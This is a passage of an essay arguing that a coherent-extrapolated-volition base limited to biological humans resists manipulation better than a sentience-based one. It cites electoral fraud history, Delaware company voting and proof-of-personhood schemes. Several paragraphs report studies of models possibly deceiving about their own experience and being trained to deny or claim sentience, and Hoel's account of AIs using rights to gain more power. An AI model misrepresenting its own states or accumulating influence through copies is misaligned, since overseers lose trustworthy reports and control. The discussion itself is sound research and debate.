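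Evidence from studies of deception is mixed. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) gave seven models a prompt that told them to keep focusing on their own focus but did not mention consciousness. Six of the models never claimed experience without the prompt but did so in 66 to 100 percent of trials with it. The seventh, Claude 4 Opus, claimed experience in every trial, with or without the prompt. In another experiment, suppressing a Llama model's internal features linked to deception and role-play made such claims more common, which might suggest that models are pretending when they deny having experience.

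Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They asked openly available models many questions about their sentience, then used several methods to detect whether a model internally treats a statement as true. The models denied being sentient, and the methods gave no clear sign that they were lying. Kaiser and Enderby count this as evidence against sentience in those systems.

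A manipulator could easily get past even a perfect lie detector, since a system can be sincere and wrong. If training leads a model to represent itself as conscious, it will pass when it says that it is. A better test might check whether a model's self-reports track states that an experimenter has set. Berg and colleagues describe work by Lindsey in which models could sometimes detect a concept that researchers had inserted into their internal activity. This is evidence that a model can report on itself, but nobody knows how to insert a feeling and confirm that the model feels it. Berg and colleagues also cite work by Plunkett and colleagues in which training improved this kind of self-knowledge, so a maker could train a model to pass that test as well.

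### When passing is cheaper than feeling

Computer scientists who study *strategic classification* ask what happens when people know the rule they are judged by and can change themselves to satisfy it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with an example from school admissions. The number of books in a family's home predicts success at school well, so an admissions office might use it. Parents who learn this can fill the attic with books that nobody will read.

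Their model is a game with two moves. A player called Jury publishes a rule, then a player called Contestant decides whether to change how they look to Jury, which has a cost. Contestant gets −1 if rejected and +1 if accepted, so being accepted instead of rejected is worth 2. Contestant therefore makes the lowest-cost change that satisfies the rule if it costs less than 2, and otherwise changes nothing.

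A maker of digital minds has an extra option, which is to build minds that really are sentient. Let *v* be what one more member is worth to the maker, *f* the cost of a system that passes without feeling anything, and *r* the cost of a sentient one. There are three possible results:

- If *f* is less than both *r* and *v*, the maker submits fakes.
- If *r* is less than both *f* and *v*, the maker submits sentient minds.
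- If *f* and *r* are both more than *v*, the maker submits nothing.

For example, suppose half the weight is worth $8 trillion to someone. That person needs 8 billion minds, so each is worth $1,000. If designing a program that passes costs $10 billion and each copy costs one cent, the total is $10.08 billion, or $1.26 per member. This is far cheaper than filling 8 billion attics because the maker pays for the design only once.

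Examiners could respond with a harder test. Suppose it raises the cost of faking to $50 per member, while a sentient mind costs $100 billion to design and $10 to copy. With the design cost spread across the copies, each sentient mind costs $22.50, so the maker switches to them. A harder test can make faking more expensive, but it doesn't raise the cost of making sentient minds, which would have to exceed $1,000 each before the maker gave up.

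Examiners also can't rely on keeping the test secret. Hardt and colleagues note that the details may leak and that outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. CEV may involve only one round of decisions, which would give outsiders less to learn from. But a manipulator could still test designs against every published theory of consciousness and submit a wide range of them.

Harder tests also burden honest applicants. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) shows that the rule that best protects an institution against gaming can be very hard on the people being judged. It also discusses research in which such a rule wrongly rejects only members of a disadvantaged group and wrongly accepts members of an advantaged one. A demanding sentience test might likewise turn away an upload with nobody to pay for a lengthy examination, while admitting minds that a wealthy company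 had built and prepared for it.

### One percent of a trillion

A sentience test with an error rate that would be excellent in medicine still fails against mass production. Suppose the test wrongly passes 1 percent of systems that feel nothing, and someone submits a trillion such systems. Ten billion would pass, which is more than the number of living humans. By the share formula given earlier, they would hold 55.6 percent of the weight.

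| Systems submitted | Admitted with a 1% error rate | Share of the weight | Error rate that would limit them to 1% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 100 million | 1.2% | 1 in 124 |
| 1 trillion | 10 billion | 55.6% | 1 in 12,400 |
| 100 trillion | 1 trillion | 99.2% | 1 in 1.24 million |

If the number of candidates grows a hundredfold, the test's error rate must fall to a hundredth of what it was to keep their share of the membership the same. Examiners cannot choose a safe error rate in advance unless they also limit how many candidates each maker may submit.

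The table assumes that each system's result is independent of the others, which would not be true of copies. A trillion identical programs would all pass or all fail. If the test wrongly passes 1 percent of designs, a maker with one design has a 1 percent chance of getting every copy admitted. With 300 unrelated designs, the chance that at least one passes is 95 percent. A maker who can try designs on the test beforehand would copy one that has already passed.

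Nobody could measure a sentience test's error rate very well. Doctors can check a blood test against patients whose condition they have confirmed in some other way. To check a sentience test, examiners would need digital minds that they already knew had no feelings, including some built to imitate feeling. The Global Priorities Institute describes a related puzzle in which several physical and functional properties usually occur together with consciousness in humans, and it is unclear what evidence could reveal which of them matters when only some are present. Digital minds are likely to have some of these properties without the others.

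Many people would prefer a lenient test where suffering is at stake. The Global Priorities Institute notes the intuition that overlooking a sentient being is worse than attributing sentience to something that feels nothing, though it leaves open whether this is right. If examiners wrongly protect a billion unfeeling programs from cruelty, people lose some money and convenience, but if they wrongly give those programs a share of control over the future, whoever made the programs gains that control. One threshold is therefore unlikely to suit both purposes. Builders could set a low bar for protection and a much higher one for membership, but a maker could still build minds that really do feel.

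### Sentient minds made to vote one way

Researchers might solve the science of consciousness, or the AI that runs CEV might solve it for them. Builders have to choose the membership rule themselves, but they could define it as "every sentient being" and leave the AI to find out which beings are sentient. A superintelligence might then detect every mind that fakes sentience. This would remove the false positives and much of the concern about gaming raised in the last few pages.

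A perfect sentience test would not stop a maker who builds sentient minds with chosen preferences. Suppose a church makes a trillion digital people who can feel joy and pain, and designs all of them to want everyone to live under its law. The test detects only sentience, so it correctly admits them all. They then hold 99.2 percent of the weight, the same share that a trillion successful fakes would have. Better science would not change this result, because the test made no mistakes.

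*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes *gaming*, which changes a rule's verdict but not the quality the rule is meant to detect, from *improvement*, which changes both. This distinction helps separate the two cases. For example, a software company might favor applicants who contribute to public coding projects. Applicants who contribute have improved if writing the code makes them better engineers, but have gamed the rule if it only makes them look better.

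An employer is glad when applicants improve, because it wants skilled engineers. Making sentient minds is also improvement in this sense, since the minds really have the quality that the test detects. But the builders of CEV wanted to know whom to count, not to reward people for producing as many sentient beings as possible. The test gives makers a reason to change who is counted by creating more sentient minds.

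Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that encourages improvement over gaming requires solving a problem of cause and effect, such as whether writing public code produces skill or only reflects it. The designer of a sentience test would have to find out which features of a system produce feeling. That knowledge would help researchers reject fakes, but it would also give makers reliable instructions for building systems that qualify for membership. The Global Priorities Institute asks whether malevolent actors could misuse accurate information about the physical basis of sentience on a large scale. A membership rule based on sentience would give them a strong incentive to do so.

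Examiners could make the plan more expensive by requiring candidates to be running, which would exclude Dr. Evil's stored uploads. But the definition of sentience concerns what a being *can* experience, so a person under anesthesia still counts as sentient. And if a minute of activity were enough to qualify, Dr. Evil could run the copies in batches and then store them again.

Weighting members by how much they experience would not help either. It would penalize very simple programs, but it would reward whoever owned the most hardware. In Bostrom and Shulman's view, the amount of conscious experience grows with both the number of copies and how long an experience lasts for the mind having it. A mind run twice as fast has the same experience in half the time, so a maker could gain weight by buying faster computers and letting the same minds live through more subjective years.

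Asking minds whether they endorse the preferences they were given may not be a reliable test, because a maker can also design the endorsement. A person who discovers that someone planted an idea in their head may well reject it, but a mind can be built to approve. Bostrom and Shulman worry about a similar problem they call engineered consent, in which a mind could approve of its own creation even though its life is miserable. They do not think that giving an AI specific motivations is generally wrong. A digital person who is happy with a built-in faith may have values as coherent as those of a human raised in one.

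To tell the church's members apart from other digital people, the builders of CEV would have to look at who made them, how many were made, and why. None of these facts is evidence about sentience. A rule that uses them may be good, but it has to supplement the sentience test with a limit based on a mind's origin or maker.

### Training minds to fail

A company may want the minds it makes to fail a sentience test. If its digital workers counted as sentient, it might have to pay them, limit their hours or ask for their consent, so it could profit from training them to deny that they feel anything. DeTure argues that AI companies already have strong incentives to train such denials, whether or not the denials are true.

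DeTure held 4,595 conversations with 115 models. Each model chose a creative writing prompt for its own enjoyment, responded to it, and then answered questions about what the experience had been like. Models denied having preferences in 11.4 percent of the conversations, and 18 percent of the later answers contained denials. The rate rose much more in some models, from 5 to 85 percent in GPT-5.1 and from 2.5 to 100 percent in Kimi-K2.5.

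DeTure calls this trained misrepresentation, which is a stronger claim than the data support. A model can choose a writing prompt without enjoying anything, so the choice does not prove that a later denial is false. Šekrst argues, more defensibly, that a trained denial of consciousness is no better as evidence than a trained claim of it, because training explains the answer in both cases.

Under CEV, a government could gain from gaming the test in both directions. If it ran a billion sentient workers, it might expect most of them to oppose it. It could train those workers to fail the test, then submit a billion loyal minds trained to pass. Ishikawa and colleagues switched between the two results just by reversing the sign of a reward. A perfect test would admit the workers despite their false denials, but it would also admit the loyal minds if they were sentient.

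## How a human-only rule resists manipulation

A perfect sentience test would admit the church's trillion digital people, but a human-only rule would give them no weight, and nobody would need to find out what they feel. Examiners would check only whether a candidate is a biological human, and biological humans are very hard to manufacture in bulk.

The argument can be set out in numbered steps:

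1. A very capable AI that acts on people's combined wishes would shape everyone's future, so some people would pay heavily for a larger share of the weight.
2. If the result depends on how many members hold a view, adding members who hold it moves the result toward that view.
3. People will be able to make digital minds quickly and cheaply, and to choose what those minds want.
4. Some of those minds may be sentient. A perfect sentience test would admit them, and an imperfect one would admit fakes as well.
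5. Nobody can make humans quickly or cheaply, or reliably choose what a human will want.
6. Officials can check whether someone is a biological human far more easily than whether a program has feelings.
7. If leaving out digital minds is a mistake, the members' extrapolated volitions can correct it. A manufactured majority, once inside, could protect its own position.
8. Therefore a base limited to biological humans is harder to manipulate by making minds than one open to every being that passes a sentience test.

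Someone could accept every step of the argument and still believe that an upload is a person with full moral status. The conclusion also compares only two rules, so another rule might be better than both. The conclusion does not depend on step 7, which extends Yudkowsky's reason for starting from existing humans. That step matters to builders who accept the comparison but must still decide whether the protection is worth excluding minds that may deserve membership.

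### What a bright line saves

Legal scholars distinguish *rules*, which settle in advance what counts, from *standards*, which leave someone to settle it case by case. *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) gives the example of a police officer who may ticket anyone driving faster than 55 miles per hour. The officer decides how fast a car was going, but not what speed is too fast or which speeders to excuse. An officer told only to "ensure safe driving" would decide all three.

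Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to use, both for people working out what they may do and for whoever judges them afterward. Which is cheaper overall therefore depends heavily on the number of cases. If a rule costs $10 billion more to write than a standard but saves $100 per candidate, it is cheaper once there are more than 100 million candidates. Examining Dr. Evil's trillion copies one by one at $100 each would cost $100 trillion, roughly what the whole world produces in a year.

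The human-only rule is also easy to write, but only because it defines membership by species instead of drawing on research about sentience. Builders who adopt it do not have to decide before the AI runs which theory of consciousness is right.

Kaplow distinguishes how simple a law is from whether it is a rule or a standard. A sentience test could also be a rule, if builders published a list of indicators and admitted anything that had enough of them. People would then know in advance who qualifies. Kaplow counts this as an advantage of rules, since people are more likely to follow a law when they can easily find out how it applies to them. In a membership test, however, advance knowledge is dangerous because manipulators can build minds to match the list. A human-only rule can be public without this danger, since knowing the rule doesn't help anyone produce humans faster.

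Giving examiners discretion also attracts people who want to influence them. Schauer (1991) argues in *Playing by the Rules* that rules are a way to allocate power among decision-makers. A sentience test gives much of that power to the examiners, so a government that could appoint them might get its own minds admitted without improving those minds. Examiners have much less to decide under a human-only rule, so there is less to gain from controlling them.

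### Wrong results, and the trouble with exceptions

Schauer describes a rule as an entrenched generalization. A minimum driving age of 16, for example, rests on the idea that only responsible people should drive. Some 15-year-olds would drive responsibly and some 40-year-olds do not, so the age limit is sometimes wrong. It remains a rule only as long as officials follow it in those cases too. An official who waives it for every responsible 15-year-old is applying the reason behind it and treating age as a rough guide.

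Following a rule this strictly can be harsh. In *United States v. Locke*, a case Schauer cites, a badly drafted statute required people to file "before December 31". The plaintiffs filed on December 31, and the Supreme Court held them to the literal deadline.

Human-only membership is presumably meant to count everyone with a claim to be heard while keeping out minds that someone made to sway the result. The rule makes mistakes on both counts, since it excludes an upload whom a hospital scanned decades ago and nobody ever copied, but includes a child whose parents conceived her to gain influence.

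If builders added an exception for clear cases of genuine digital persons, like the hospital's upload, they would have to examine every digital mind whose maker claimed it, including a trillion from Dr. Evil. Schauer discusses a similar argument about judges by the legal theorist Duncan Kennedy. If judges may set a rule aside when it conflicts with important enough values, they have to weigh those values in every case, including the many in which they end up following the rule, because they cannot otherwise know that a case is ordinary.

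Schauer finds the argument logically compelling but thinks it misdescribes real courts, where judges often apply rules whose results they dislike. He argues that many legal rules have *presumptive* force, meaning that judges follow them unless the reasons against are strong enough. Builders could similarly presume that digital minds are not members and make anyone who disagrees prove otherwise. This would reduce wrongful admissions, but a manipulator with a lot at stake would pay for the proof, and the hospital's upload might have nobody to pay for hers.

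### Why rivals might hold to the line

A membership rule also has to survive pressure from people who would gain by changing it. Yudkowsky's political argument treats living people as a Schelling point, which the economist Thomas Schelling himself called a *focal point*. Schelling asked people how they would meet a stranger in New York City if the two could not communicate, and many chose Grand Central Station at noon. Other places would have worked as well, but each person could expect the other to think of this one.

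He applied the same idea to limits in war. Two armies can both recognize "no poison gas" as a limit without discussing it, but "some gas" raises questions about how much and where.

A threshold for sentience is open to the same kind of dispute. Suppose builders admit digital minds that have at least 10 of 14 indicators of consciousness. A company whose minds have nine will argue, correctly, that nine is nearly ten. If it succeeds, a company whose minds have eight can make the same argument, and by then people have less reason to expect the threshold to hold. Each step is too small to be worth fighting. Under a human-only rule, admitting even one digital mind is a visible change, so opponents can expect further requests and have a reason to resist immediately.

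This works only if people recognize the human line. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026), an article for the Future of Life Institute, cites a June 2026 poll of registered American voters. In it, 77 percent said people should always treat AI as a tool under human control, and only 11 percent thought advanced AI systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. The poll concerned AI systems, though, and support for the line might be much weaker if the excluded mind were an upload of somebody's mother.

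### Slow, costly and hard to steer

Brakel points out that "one person, one vote" assumes that nobody can mass-produce persons. That has held so far because children take years to raise, are expensive, and often disagree with their parents.

Roger Dearnaley, who wrote *3. Uploading* and other essays on AI alignment, uses these facts to set a criterion for new kinds of voter. If someone found a way to generate an upload of a person who never existed, Dearnaley would deny the upload a vote if the procedure were significantly faster, cheaper or more predictable in its political results than having a child and raising it to 18. The criterion does not require a ban on making such minds, and it applies regardless of what they run on. He thinks we would also have to worry about packed votes if people could clone humans and grow them to adulthood in much less than 18 years.

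The table below compares children with digital copies. It assumes that raising a child to 18 costs $300,000 in a rich country and $20,000 in a poor one. It also assumes that a digital mind fills one terabyte of storage, which costs $20, and that each further copy needs only a gigabyte if the maker stores the shared parts once. These are round numbers chosen for illustration. The 18 years come from Dearnaley's criterion, and the single night comes from Brakel, who writes that an AI system can be duplicated into thousands or millions of near-identical versions overnight.

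| New member | Time to add a million | Cost of a million | Cost of 1% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child raised in a rich country | 18 years, plus pregnancy | $300 billion | $24 trillion |
| Child raised in a poor country | 18 years, plus pregnancy | $20 billion | $1.6 trillion |
| Digital copy stored in full | One night | $20 million | $1.6 billion |
| Digital copy storing only its differences | One night | $20,000 | $1.6 million |

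A million new members would hold only about one part in 8,000 of the weight, so a manipulator needs far more. Even a child raised in a poor country costs a thousand times as much as a full copy of a digital mind and a million times as much as a compressed one, so a tenfold error in any price would not change the ranking. Requiring digital minds to be running might change it. If each needed $20,000 of hardware to itself, it would cost as much as that child, though it would still be ready much sooner.

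Someone who creates humans to add them to the extrapolation base might not have to wait 18 years for them to count. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) includes infants, so nine months would be enough. The maker would save most of the cost of raising the child but lose the chance to teach the child anything first.

The value of that chance can be put into a formula. Let *p* be the probability that a new member supports the maker's aim, and assume that members who do not support it oppose it. Each new member then adds 2*p* − 1 supporters on average, after subtracting opponents. If a member costs *c* to produce, each net supporter costs

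*c* / (2*p* − 1)

If raising a child costs $20,000 and the child has a 70 percent chance of agreeing, each net supporter costs $50,000. If children are equally likely to agree or disagree, no amount of spending gains net supporters on average. If a copy costs two cents and has a 99 percent chance of agreeing, each net supporter costs about two cents.

The formula also shows why a procedure that is too cheap fails Dearnaley's criterion even if its results are unpredictable. If each mind costs two cents and has only a 51 percent chance of agreeing, a net supporter still costs just $1 on average.

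Extrapolation would probably make children an even less reliable way to pass on convictions. A designer can test many digital minds and copy one whose convictions survive extrapolation, but parents cannot select a child this way.

Unplanned copying could also shift the members' values. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) predicted that fast, cheap replication might once again make Darwinian evolution of values a powerful force. Most uploads would come to value life even when it was hard or short, and they would reproduce quickly. An extrapolation base open to uploads would then shift toward whatever values lead minds to copy themselves. Selection also acts on humans, but more slowly, because a human generation takes decades.

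### Checking who is human

For now, anyone can tell a person from a program by meeting them. Counting human bodies also settles how many members there are, which is one of the hardest questions about copies. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, yet Dearnaley notes that nobody has ever suggested they should split one person's moral weight between them.

Each person has only one body, so human bodies can partly replace the trusted authority that Douceur's networks needed. Governments make mistakes about people, for instance by leaving the dead on voter rolls, and someone could forge a million birth certificates. But forgery would gain nothing under CEV, because the AI needs actual minds to extrapolate and would not find the people named on the certificates.

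### How much of the protection comes from biology

Yudkowsky's phrase "existing humans" limits membership to one species and also makes it a *closed list*, fixed at a stated date so that nobody made later can join. A closed list could include any kind of mind. It would defeat Dr. Evil even if uploads were eligible, provided the date fell before he made the copies.

The table shows what each restriction does.

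| Who is eligible | Membership stays open | List closes before anyone makes copies | List closes a week after makers learn the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological humans | Makers can add only children | Nobody new joins | Only babies already on the way join |
| Any sentient mind | Makers can copy without limit | Nobody new joins | A week's worth of copies joins |

If the membership list closes early enough, requiring members to be human adds no protection against copying, because the cutoff date already excludes every later mind, whether a baby or an upload. The requirement matters when manipulators have time to prepare before the cutoff. With a week's notice, a manipulator could fill an archive with copies but could not start and finish a pregnancy. An earlier date would help, although people could then argue over which date to choose.

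Biology also makes the date easier to enforce. A doctor can estimate a person's age, and births usually have witnesses. A new copy of a ten-year-old upload has ten years of memories, and its maker can put any date on the file. A closed list that included digital minds would need reliable records of when each one began.

Until someone creates a digital person, a closed list of all persons and a closed list of all humans contain the same names. If no existing AI is a person, an AI lab that fixed its list today could get the same protection without mentioning species in the rule. Limiting the list to humans would still protect the lab if an examiner wrongly decided that an existing AI was a person.

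### The slide from one right to all of them

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) defend a similar rule in law. They report that at least four states have already explicitly prohibited AI personhood, while Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent would run on its own.

They separate *natural* personhood, which belongs to humans because of what they are, from *juristic* personhood, which the law gives to corporations for practical reasons. They argue that natural personhood requires a unified consciousness that lasts over time and includes strongly good and bad experiences. They think current artificial neural networks are unlikely to be conscious at all, and that any consciousness they did have would not be of this kind. They object to juristic personhood for AI because they think almost any right given to AI starts a slide toward a "rights monster" that disempowers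 humans.

Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, explains how limited rights for AIs might grow into full human rights. AIs can argue for their own rights, and people relate to them in ways they never would to a company. An AI running a company would inherit the rights that companies have accumulated over centuries, including the right to spend money to influence elections. Some AIs would then use the rights they had to obtain more.

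Hoel notes that people can clone AIs but not humans, so AIs with a vote would rapidly outweigh all human voters. Hoel and Aguirre also argue that frontier AI systems increasingly resemble swarms, which makes them worse candidates for personhood. This bears on copying too, because builders would have to decide whether to count a swarm as one member or thousands.

The argument about consciousness doesn't address copying, and it would stop justifying exclusion if engineers built the right kind of mind. Hoel thinks it would be inappropriate to rule out AI personhood merely because a mind runs on silicon, and wants rights to stay with humans and their organizations "at least in the short-term". Campaign spending is also a separate problem, because a single wealthy AI could fund campaigns without making any copies. CEV would also discount opinions that depended on misleading advertisements.

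AIs with only partial rights could still gain power through numbers. In *Debatable AI Persons*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers scaling an AI's rights to the probability that it is a person, and warns that large numbers of such AIs could sway elections. At the prices in the earlier table, if each compressed copy had a tenth of a member's weight, 1 percent of the total weight would cost only $16 million, instead of $1.6 million.

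Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, dispute the wider claim that giving AIs rights means losing control of them. They argue that US law would permit a mandatory off-switch even for AIs it recognized as natural persons with fundamental rights. The switch would have to suspend the AI reversibly, with its weights and state saved, because permanent deletion would be harder to justify. If they are right, a government could give an AI a right to continued existence and still suspend it in an emergency.

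Membership in the extrapolation base cannot be turned off in a comparable way, so the danger of copying is a strong reason to deny digital minds membership but a weak reason to deny them protection.

### Other lines that rivals could choose

Hoel and Aguirre's slide is most worrying if there is no good place to stop once people have given up the human-only rule. The Arbital commenter who doubted that equal weight for living people was a natural stopping place listed several alternatives, some of which favor the people proposing them. In the commenter's example, Carol, who is rich, wants weight to follow present influence, and Evelyn, who has many children, wants to count future generations. A company with a million digital workers would presumably favor counting every person, human or digital.

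The commenter also asks what a fair-minded person should do on becoming dictator of the world tomorrow. The dictator could divide all resources equally among living people or leave everyone with what they already have, but people would justifiably object to either. Greater wealth would not end the dispute, because many people have wishes about the world as a whole that would still compete for resources.

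This objection does not affect the argument from cost, because children will be slow and expensive to raise whether or not anyone finds it natural to draw the line at humans. But that cost protects CEV only while the human-only rule is in force, and rivals who can point to another simple rule might replace it all at once. "Every person counts" is as easy to state as "every human counts", and it has more moral appeal. According to Brakel, who rejects the comparison, the United Foundation for AI Rights already likens bans on AI personhood to laws that denied women the vote.

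Several focal points also make a complete slide less likely, because people who abandon one conspicuous line may settle on the next. Dearnaley proposes such a line in *3. Uploading*. The proposal counts only the original biological individual, so an upload inherits that person's vote and has to share it with any further copies, and nobody would gain voting weight by making copies. Anyone who rejects this proposal for fear of a slide would have to explain why rivals could agree on who has a human body but not on who used to have one.

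## What happens to membership rules in practice

People have tried to get around voting rules for centuries. Many of those rules used criteria as easy to check as the human-only rule, but several still failed because people could manufacture the required qualification.

### Owners made on paper

From the fifteenth century, a man could vote in an English county election if he owned a freehold (property held outright) worth at least 40 shillings a year. The rule outlasted the Reform Act of 1832, and owners did not have to live in the county (Salmon 2026, *Who could vote?*). Property other than land, such as church pews, burial plots and canal shares, could also qualify a man to vote, and an inquiry in 1846 identified almost 600 kinds of qualification.

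A landowner who wanted more votes could divide one property among several friends. Parliament banned this in the 1690s, but in the next century some owners still handed over a freehold just before an election and took it back right after.

Even tying votes to a fixed set of properties did not keep the number of voters constant. In some towns each vote belonged to a particular plot, called a burgage, but owners could create extra votes by splitting or transferring plots. ECPPEC's *An introduction to how many people could, and did, vote*, from a research project on eighteenth-century elections, reports that in Pontefract the number of voters rose from about 130 in 1700 to over 250 in 1715 and was back at 130 by 1774.

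In other towns the vote belonged to freemen, and the town's governing body could create more. Critics accused Liverpool's governing body of admitting more than 380 before the election of 1734. But a sudden rise is weak evidence of abuse by itself. A historian who studied the 320 freemen Liverpool admitted before the 1802 election found no wrongdoing. Some patrons preferred to shrink the electorate. The Luttrell family allegedly let houses in Minehead fall into ruin so that they would no longer qualify anyone to vote.

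The best-described scheme comes from Scotland. Before 1832, a county vote could rest on a "superiority", a feudal right that its holder could sell separately from the land. The Spectator put the price at £600 to £1,200. Reformers promised to end such votes, but landowners soon found a way to make them for almost nothing.

Hansard's *Motion for a Return*, part of the official record of parliamentary debates, includes a speech in which a member named Craufurd explained how landowners created voters. Under the 1832 rules, a man could vote if he held a life-rent, a right to income from a property for life, of at least £10 a year. A landowner would sell a £10 life-rent to a man who wanted to vote, and the buyer would pay with a written promise of £200. The yearly interest on that promise was also £10, so the two payments canceled out and the buyer gained a vote without any money changing hands.

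Craufurd said that a candidate in Peeblesshire had won by 361 votes to 358 with the help of about fifty such voters. In Bute, a correspondent counted about 110 of them, no more than fifteen of whom lived there, in an electorate of 1,073. Craufurd was attacking his opponents, so these figures come from one side. He admitted that his own side had made some fictitious votes in self-defense, as one would expect when each party fears that the other will do it first.

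The law also required a new owner to hold the property for six months before July 31. Craufurd had a list of 34 new owners in Peebles, all with deeds dated January 28, 29 or 30. A waiting period, like the one a participant in *Ideas wanted* suggested for new uploads, does little to stop people who know when it starts.

Finding people to hold the votes was harder than producing the paperwork. Craufurd quoted a lawyer, John Hope, who spent nearly two months in 1837 looking for 17 men to take votes on a client's farms. The next year Hope needed only two, found one, and put himself down as the other. A landowner could create any number of qualifications but still had to find a man for each who would vote as he was told, whereas someone who can build minds to order does not have to search for voters.

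Craufurd wanted to require voters to live in the county. Parliament instead restricted votes based on split property, in towns in 1867 and in counties in 1884. During the 1884 debate, recorded in Hansard, one member asked why people who owned a fixed income from land should lose their votes, and complained that the government had never satisfactorily explained what a fictitious vote was. He defined it as a vote whose holder had paid nothing for the qualification. This definition is sensible, but an official has to investigate each sale to apply it.

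Fictitious voters who were already enrolled kept their votes until they died. Creating more became pointless in 1918, when Parliament extended the vote to men in general and dividing a house no longer produced voters. This supports the argument for a human-only rule. Bans on misuse required officials to judge whether a transaction was genuine, but landowners could not create voters once the vote came with being a man.

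### Companies at the polls

Some towns in Delaware still give votes to companies, which people can create by filing paperwork. In the best-known case, Newark's city charter let companies that owned property vote in referendums on borrowing. Each company had one vote, however many properties it owned, but one person could vote on behalf of several companies.

On June 19, 2018, Newark, Delaware, asked voters to approve borrowing $27.6 million. According to *Newark asks state to eliminate LLC voting rights from city charter* (Shannon, 2019), the senior lawyer of one development company cast 31 votes, a developer cast ten, and others cast nine, eight, eight and five. These votes did not change the result, because all four questions passed by wide margins. Spotlight Delaware, a news outlet, dates the episode to 2019, but that is the year the city responded.

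The Associated Press' *Newark Could Consider Law Barring Some from Voting Twice* (2018) traces the rule to the 1960s, when it was meant to give out-of-town owners a say on tax increases. Developers later began setting up a separate limited liability company (LLC) for each project to limit their legal risks, and gained votes as a side effect. The scientist who splits into a trillion branches to test hypotheses would also gain voting weight by accident.

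In March 2019 the Newark city council voted unanimously to ask the state to change the charter. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill 109* (2019), signed that July, ended company voting in borrowing referendums and limited anyone who qualified as both a voter and an owner to one vote. The new criterion, as worded in the news headline *Only person with 'heartbeat,' not companies, should vote in Newark elections* (2019), would also exclude an upload.

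The council's proposal still allowed nonresident owners to vote, and a local critic pointed out that a child or a foreign national who owned property would qualify. Council members seemed willing to restrict the vote further but wanted to research whether they legally could. "We'll move forward as it is and fix it later," one of them said.

Fenwick Island, a beach town with about 400 full-time residents, goes further than Newark did and lets companies and trusts vote for the town council. *In Delaware, corporations can vote in local elections* (Nissenbaum, 2026) reports that the town's voters include a 65-room hotel. According to WHYY's *‘The stuff of science fiction’*, 214 such entities made up 12 percent of registered voters as of October 2025, and entities cast 109 votes in the 2024 election, about a quarter of the total.

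Unlike Newark, Fenwick Island limits each human to one ballot, cast either as a resident or for an entity. But Spotlight Delaware notes that the charter sets no limit on how many entities can register through one property, and no minimum share each must own. If fifty companies jointly owned a cottage, all fifty could register, though they would need fifty people to vote for them. The lowest-placed winner beat the highest-placed loser by 42 votes in 2023 and 55 in 2024.

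Entities could have decided a seat at these margins, but that doesn't show that anyone created entities to win one. The mayor says most of the entities are family trusts that hold homes, and argues that owners who pay the town's taxes and obey its ordinances should have a say in who runs it. That claim is reasonable, and a strict rule against entities would override it for a retired couple whose house belongs to a trust.

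The American Civil Liberties Union of Delaware sued, and Judge Craig Karsnitz dismissed the case in May 2026. He reasoned that Delaware law already treats companies as persons, and that each human in Fenwick Island gets one vote, the same as each entity. The ruling shows that "one person, one vote" offers little protection when the number of persons can grow. Equal weights in coherent extrapolated volition have the same weakness. They fix how much each member counts, but the people who decide what qualifies as a member control how many members there are.

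The state may now change the criterion, but even a simple change can take years when the people who benefit from the old rule have a case for keeping it. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 430* would amend the constitution so that "only natural persons may vote" in any election in the state. It passed on June 30, 2026, but needs a two-thirds vote in each house, and the next General Assembly must pass it again. According to ACLU of Delaware's *Voting is for the people. Not corporations*, the state supreme court paused the ACLU's appeal on November 13 to give legislators time to consider the amendment. Delaware House Republicans (2026) report that their members overwhelmingly opposed the amendment, and a 2023 bill against entity voting never passed.

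### One person, one account

Websites face a version of the same problem, the Sybil attack, in which one person pretends to be many. Several projects have tried to stop it by admitting each living human exactly once, which is close to what a human-only rule requires.

In *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020), the computer scientist Bryan Ford compares methods for *proof of personhood*, which means showing that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account, ideally without revealing who that person is. Ford favors what he calls pseudonym parties, which are public gatherings held in several places at the same time. Organizers close the entrances and give each person one anonymous token on the way out. Nobody can collect two tokens, because the gatherings are simultaneous. The method needs no documents or eye scans, but people have to attend again whenever the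 tokens expire.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that proves its holder is a person and reveals nothing else. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one, and cryptography prevents websites from linking what the same holder does on different sites. The design depends on AI systems being unable to turn up in person or forge the credentials. Someone could still get a credential from each of several issuers, so the proposal aims to limit how many accounts a person can have, not to guarantee one per person. That limit is enough to slow spam, but letting some people hold several credentials would be a serious flaw in a system of equal votes.

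Both designs try to establish that a human is present when the system issues the token or credential, but neither can guarantee that the same human controls it afterward. This problem arose on Idena, a network whose members proved they were human by solving puzzles online during the same few minutes, so that nobody could take the test repeatedly under different names. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman found in *Compressed to 0* (2024) that operators got around this by paying other people to solve the puzzles. These people were real and distinct, but the operators held the keys to their accounts and kept most of the rewards.

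World, a company formerly called Worldcoin, scans people's irises to check that they have not enrolled before. In 2023, news outlets reported that resellers in China were offering verified accounts for about $30, some of them apparently obtained by scanning people in poorer countries. An accurate scanner does not prevent such sales, because a different person opened each account. Kenya suspended World's scanning in 2023 and Spain did so in 2024, but mainly over how the company handled personal data.

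If each account carried a vote in a worldwide election and still sold for $30, buying 80 million votes, or 1 percent of the human vote, would cost $2.4 billion. Raising that many children in a poor country would cost $1.6 trillion. The price of an account would surely rise as sellers realized they were selling votes, but buying the votes of existing people would probably remain cheaper than raising new voters.

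CEV is much less exposed to this attack than an online vote. If a woman sold an iris scan for $30, CEV would still extrapolate her own wishes, so the buyer would gain nothing unless the sale also changed her considered wishes.
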